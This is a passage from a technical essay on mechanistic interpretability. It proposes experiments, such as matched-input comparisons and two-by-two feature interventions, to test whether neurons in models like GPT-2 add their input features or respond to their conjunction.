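The low figure shows that PolySAE doesn't simply give its strongest interactions to the most frequent pairs. It is weaker evidence that the interactions represent meaning, because arbitrary interaction strengths would also be unrelated to frequency. The comparison with .82 adds little, because covariance itself measures how features vary together, while PolySAE's interaction strength comes from the decoder's weights. Even a strong weight has no effect on tokens where either feature is absent.

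More direct evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how well example sentences matched the combined concept that each pair of features suggested. Of 70,000 pairs with a noticeable interaction, 12% scored above 0.9. But both features were active in every example, and a sentence about coffee and a famous brand may fit the combined concept regardless of what the decoder does with the product. Pairs that occur together but interact weakly would be the natural comparison.

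The researchers also used PolySAE to steer GPT-2 Small toward 27 combined concepts. With PolySAE's directions for Canada and oil, the model completed a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". With the ordinary SAE's directions, it wrote "Trans Mountain pipeline". PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank more than the ordinary SAE's did for 21 of the 27 concepts. The researchers steered by adding the two features' individual directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, without the product term. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE learned useful separate directions, and any joint effect they had on the output arose in GPT-2's later layers.

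## Tests that could separate the accounts

None of these experiments holds a neuron's total input constant while changing how many features supply it. The additive account and the strong version of the conjunctive account predict different results for that comparison. Switching two features on and off separately can also show where in the neuron a joint effect arises.

### One input of 2 against two inputs of 1

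One test compares a downstream neuron's output on two groups of tokens. Suppose the neuron's connection weights are all 1. In the first group, a single upstream feature is active at strength 2 and adds 1·2 = 2 to the neuron's input. In the second, two features are each active at strength 1 and together add 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. The rest of the neuron's input is the same for both groups. If the neuron responds only to the weighted sum, its output is the same for both groups, whatever its activation function. If the number of active features matters separately from the sum, the outputs differ, and the conjunctive account predicts a higher output for the pair.

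Real tokens rarely have exactly equal totals, so a researcher would pair tokens whose totals differ by no more than, say, 0.05. The researcher should also decide beforehand how small a difference in results would be negligible. Otherwise, a sample too small and noisy to show a difference could be mistaken for support for the additive account.

For GPT-2 XL, the result of the strictest version of the test is known in advance, because a GELU neuron's output depends only on its full pre-activation. The test is informative when the total includes only some of the neuron's inputs, since it can then show which of the other inputs make the number of features seem to matter.

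Gated neurons can produce a real difference, as in the earlier comparison of "knife" and "grenade". But matching tokens separately on each of the neuron's two input sums should remove that difference, so the number of features has no effect of its own even in gated neurons.

### Rerunning the GPT-2 XL analysis

The regression by Pichat and colleagues included the number of active upstream neurons but not the weighted sum of their activations. A rerun with this control could proceed as follows:

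1. Run GPT-2 XL on ordinary text and record every occurrence of each token separately, including occurrences where the layer 1 neuron is inactive.
2. For each occurrence, multiply the activation of each of the 6,400 layer 0 neurons by its connection weight, and divide by the standard deviation of the residual stream at that point. (For exact figures, first subtract the average from each neuron's output weights, as layer normalization does.)
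3. Calculate the contributions of the embeddings, the attention heads in layers 0 and 1, and the constant terms in the same way. Check that all contributions add up to the neuron's recorded pre-activation.
4. Count how many of the 10 most strongly connected upstream neurons are active, using a cutoff chosen in advance.
5. Compare occurrences that have the same total but different counts. Do this with the input from the 10 neurons as the total, then with the input from all 6,400, and finally with the full pre-activation.

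The number of active neurons can't have any effect once the total is the full pre-activation, so the test should identify which contribution removes the effect when added to the total. Suppose the 10 neurons together contribute 2 on every token in a comparison, but tokens with two active neurons also receive 0.5 more from their embedding than tokens with one. The second active neuron then appears to add 0.5 until the total includes the embedding's contribution. This result would mean that the shared embedding, not co-activation, had made phasing look strong.

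Recording each occurrence separately matters because averages can make the number of categories a word belongs to appear to affect a neuron's output. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1. On every occurrence of "grenade", it receives 2 from the weapons neuron and outputs 1. On half the occurrences of "mortar", it receives 2 from the weapons neuron and 2 from the kitchen neuron, and outputs 3. On the other half, it receives nothing and outputs 0. The average input is 2 for both words, but the average output is 1 for "grenade" and 1.5 for "mortar", the word with two categories, even though the neuron only adds its inputs before applying the ReLU.

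Adding the total to a linear regression isn't enough either if the regression predicts the neuron's activation. Suppose four tokens add 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the input of the same ReLU neuron, which outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2. If these tokens activate 0, 0, 1 and 2 of the 10 upstream neurons, the output is a linear function of the count but not of the total. The regression then gives the total a coefficient of zero and attributes the whole effect to the count. Matching tokens on their totals or predicting the pre-activation avoids this problem.

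### Switching two features on and off

Text may contain few tokens with the right combinations of features, but a researcher can create all the combinations by intervening on a single token. The researcher takes a token on which features A and B are both active and calculates the neuron's response with both contributions, with only A's, with only B's, and with neither. Removing the contributions only from this neuron's input keeps the change from affecting other components. This matters even for neighbouring layers, because the attention heads in layer 1 process the output of layer 0 before the neurons in layer 1 do.

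The four responses give one interaction contrast before the activation function and another after it. If the divisor in layer normalization stays constant, the contrast before the function must be zero, which provides a check on the calculation. Any nonzero contrast after the function then comes from its curvature.

One token isn't enough to characterize a neuron. In an example from *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026), the neuron ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) has a contrast of zero when both inputs are 1, but −1 when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1. A researcher should report how the contrast varies over many tokens, along with the four outputs used to calculate it.

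Varying the strength of each feature in steps shows more than switching it on and off. The table compares a ReLU neuron whose input sum starts at −1 with a gated neuron. In the gated neuron, feature A feeds the gate sum and feature B feeds the linear sum, and both sums start at 0.

| Strength of A | ReLU, B at 0 | ReLU, B at 1 | ReLU, B at 2 | Gated, B at 0 | Gated, B at 1 | Gated, B at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
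| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.76 | 3.52 |

The matched-input test compares the three cells in this grid where the features' total strength is 2. The ReLU neuron outputs 1 in all three. The gated neuron outputs 0.73 when both features have strength 1, but 0 when one has strength 2 and the other has strength 0.

Finer steps would also locate the threshold. With B absent, the ReLU neuron stays at zero until A exceeds 1. With B at strength 1, it responds as soon as A exceeds 0. If the additive account is correct, B lowers A's threshold by exactly B's contribution, adjusted for the two connection weights. GELU has no sharp threshold, but its slope is one half only where the pre-activation is zero, so a researcher can look for that point instead.

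Networks whose computations are known can show whether the measurement works. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights and keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions at the output of 129 such models, and in 99 of them every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. A sound method should find almost no interaction in these models. It should also find the expected contrast in a neuron built to compute an AND.

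### What each mechanism predicts

In the next table, each feature has a weight of 1 and the starting input is zero except where the neuron has a threshold. The contrasts are for features at strength 1.

| Mechanism | Output with one feature at 2 | Output with two features at 1 | Contrast | What a strength sweep shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2 | 2 | 0 | Output rises at a constant rate |
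| Sum with a threshold of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No output until the total exceeds 1, whichever feature supplies it |
| Gate, with A and B feeding different sums | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Neither feature has an effect alone, at any strength |
| Saturation of the total at 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Output stops rising once the total reaches 1 |
| Saturation of each feature separately | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | Each feature's effect levels off, whatever the other does |

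A researcher who ran only one of the tests could easily misread a neuron. A sum with a threshold has a positive contrast but looks additive in the matched-input test. Separate saturation has zero contrast but fails the matched-input test, because the neuron's response depends on the number of features even though they don't interact. This could happen if a feature's measured strength isn't proportional to its contribution. In the table, a feature contributes 1 at strength 1 but only 1.5 at strength 2, so splitting a measured strength of 2 evenly between two features raises the total contribution from 1.5 to 2. Matching tokens on contributions instead of measured strengths removes the difference.

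A single GELU neuron shouldn't show saturation of the total, because its contrast for two features that each add 1 can't fall below about −0.08. A strongly negative contrast between two such features would point to layer normalization or to several neurons acting together.

Gated neurons also don't always behave like the gate in the table. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* describes neurons whose two weight vectors both detect the same concept. If two features each add their full strength to both sums, the output depends only on their total strength. The output is 3.52 for either one feature at strength 2 or two features at strength 1 each, while the contrast is 2.06. Equal outputs in the matched-input test therefore don't rule out a gate.

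### The nearest existing experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the matched-input test on single neurons in a language model, or a two-by-two intervention with a sweep of feature strengths. Yan and colleagues came closest. They measured a finite difference across GELU in GPT-2 Small, which leaves the rest of each token's input in place. But they removed each contribution entirely instead of varying its strength, and reported one ratio for all the neurons in a layer. The layer's inputs also came from a modified model, in which sparse approximations replaced the input weights of the earlier MLP layers.

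Their calculation produces a contrast for each neuron and then combines the contrasts, so part of the missing experiment would require little more than summarizing the same numbers differently. Other recent work, such as that by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, measures the four-part contrast at the model's output. The example in *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* is a single artificial neuron.

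### Interactions that depend on the scale

Two effects can add on one scale and interact on another. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate this in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* with a drive of 100 km. The same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes of travel time if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

Loftus (1978) explained in *On interpretation of interactions* why this is a problem for memory research. Psychologists measured the probability of a correct answer but wanted to know the quality of the memory behind it. If the curve that connects the two is unknown, an interaction in probability may be absent or reversed in memory quality. Wagenmakers and colleagues found that experimental psychologists were still largely unaware of the problem 33 years later.

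Loftus notes that the problem goes away when the exact curve is known. Inside a neuron, the curve is the activation function, which maps the pre-activation to the activation, so a researcher can report the contrast on both scales. The pre-activation shows how the neuron combines its inputs, and the activation is the better scale for measuring the neuron's effect on later layers.

The model's output has no equally natural scale, since it can be measured in logits or probabilities. The most convincing evidence in the output is therefore an interaction that no rescaling can remove. In what Loftus calls a crossover interaction, B raises the output when A is present and lowers it when A is absent. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs also preserves this reversal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a crossover interaction in GPT-2 Small. When the known name circuit was intact, replacing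 the attention heads outside it with their corrupted versions lowered the preference for the right name by 1.44 on average. When the circuit was also corrupted, the same replacement raised the preference by 1.08.

A single GELU neuron can hardly produce a crossover. If the divisor is constant, a feature always moves the pre-activation in the same direction, and GELU's output falls by at most about 0.17 as its input rises. The reversal can be much larger in a gated neuron.

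The floor of a ReLU neuron creates an exception to the rule about rescaling. ReLU turns different negative inputs into the same zero, so a plain sum can produce an AND with outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1. This looks like an interaction that no rescaling can remove, because three equal outputs stay equal on any scale. Loftus's argument covers only curves that never flatten out completely, and *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists floors and ceilings among the situations where interactions can appear or disappear with the scale. For a neuron, measuring the pre-activation solves this problem.

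A sweep with three strengths of each feature also allows a test called double cancellation, which doesn't require knowing the curve. Suppose raising B from low to medium has at least as much effect as raising A from low to medium, and the same holds from medium to high. If the features add on some scale, raising B from low to high must then have at least as much effect as raising A from low to high.

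In an example from Loftus, the output is .70 with A medium and B high, and .65 with A high and B medium. It is .45 with A low and B medium, and .35 with A medium and B low. In both comparisons, the output is larger when B is higher than A. If some rescaling of the output makes the two effects additive, the output with A low and B high must therefore be at least as large as the output with A high and B low. Outputs of .50 and .40, respectively, meet this condition, but outputs of .50 and .55 rule out any such rescaling.

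Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A product of two positive inputs also passes, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The comparison must exclude cases where a ReLU neuron outputs zero, since these outputs tie even when the underlying sums differ. Measurements are also noisy, so a single violation may be due to chance. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) addresses how to test whether an interaction is removable.

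### Interactions that depend on the choice of features

The contrast also depends on how a researcher divides an activation into features. Suppose three features contribute 3, 0 and 0 to a ReLU neuron with a starting input of −2. The neuron outputs 1, and every pair has a contrast of zero because only one feature affects the neuron. Dividing the same activation differently could give contributions of −1, 2 and 2, which produce the same output. But if the feature that contributes −1 stays in place, removing either or both of the others lowers the output to 0, so those two have a contrast of 1.

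This mixture is the kind of rotation that Ma and colleagues used as a control for learned features. It creates an interaction without changing the neuron or its total input. A researcher could, for example, choose features for their effect on the model's predictions, then repeat the test with a second set of features and with random mixtures.

Some pairs of features should give similar results in more than one set. For the transcoder features that closely match a neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the neuron's activation almost perfectly predicts when the feature is active, with a median score of at least .977, where 1 is perfect and .5 is guessing. Two such upstream features would be good candidates for a first experiment. A feature and its matching neuron can still differ in strength. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, when such a feature was the most active in the transcoder, its neuron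 typically ranked about 12th among the layer's neurons. When the feature ranked 32nd, its neuron typically ranked about 250th.

### Correlated and missing inputs

Butler and colleagues distinguish interaction, which concerns how a model responds to its inputs, from correlation between those inputs. In ordinary text, however, correlated inputs can look like an interaction. Suppose a neuron adds 1 for each of three features, A, B and C, and C is active only when A and B both are. On real tokens, the neuron outputs 0 with neither A nor B, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. The contrast is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, even though the neuron only adds.

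An intervention that removes A and B but keeps C gives outputs of 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the contrast is zero. If C is missing from the researcher's list of inputs, comparing real tokens does not reveal the problem. C could be part of the token's embedding or one of thousands of upstream neurons outside the top 10, including those that lower the neuron's input. Checking whether all the listed contributions add up to the recorded pre-activation would show that an input is missing.

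Holding C fixed can also hide a real joint effect. An attention head between the two layers might have computed C from A and B, in which case the model combined them in that head. The researcher can repeat the intervention and let the attention heads respond. Any additional contrast in the neuron's input then comes from the layers in between or from the changed divisor.

Even with a complete list of inputs, few tokens will have only one of A and B if the two nearly always occur together. A comparison of real tokens depends on those few, so researchers should report how many tokens have both, only A, only B, or neither.

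### Activations that no text produces

An intervention can produce the rare combinations, but it may also create activations that the model never has on real text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the example of replacing a component's activation with its average over many prompts, a value that may not occur on any single prompt. The calculation for one neuron is still correct because the formula applies to any input. But a large contrast has little bearing on what the neuron does if it occurs only at starting inputs the neuron never receives.

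One remedy is to take replacement values from real tokens. For example, to remove the kitchen feature from "knife", a researcher could give the kitchen neuron the activation it has on "grenade" in a similar sentence, and check that the downstream neuron's pre-activation stays within its usual range. If real tokens with the same combination exist, their outputs should agree with those from the intervention once the other inputs are matched.

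Smaller changes keep the model's activations closer to those produced by ordinary text, but they shrink the interaction. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six attention heads gradually from their original values to their replacements, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion. For a GELU neuron, halving two small contributions reduces their contrast to about a quarter. Contrasts from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the changes were equally large or if each contrast is divided by the product of its two contributions.

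### Layer normalization can favour the pair

Even if the neuron only adds its inputs, layer normalization can make the number of active features matter slightly in the matched-input test. A feature's contribution to the variance of the residual stream grows with the square of its strength, so one feature at strength 2 might add 4 to the variance, while two features with perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, add 2 in total. If everything else in the stream has a variance of 12, the standard deviation is √16 = 4 with the single feature and √14 ≈ 3.74 with the pair. Dividing an input of 2 by these standard deviations gives 0.50 for the single feature and 0.53 for the pair, so the pair has about 7% more effect.

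The advantage falls to about 0.1% if the rest of the stream has a variance of 1,000, and it disappears if the two features point in the same direction. It also disappears if tokens are matched on their inputs after the division. Bushnaq and colleagues expect normalization to be fairly easy to account for, because it can compute a more limited range of functions than an MLP layer's neurons can.

Calculating the contrast in the two-by-two intervention with a constant divisor and again with a recalculated one shows how much normalization contributes. The GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues retrained without layer normalization are another check.
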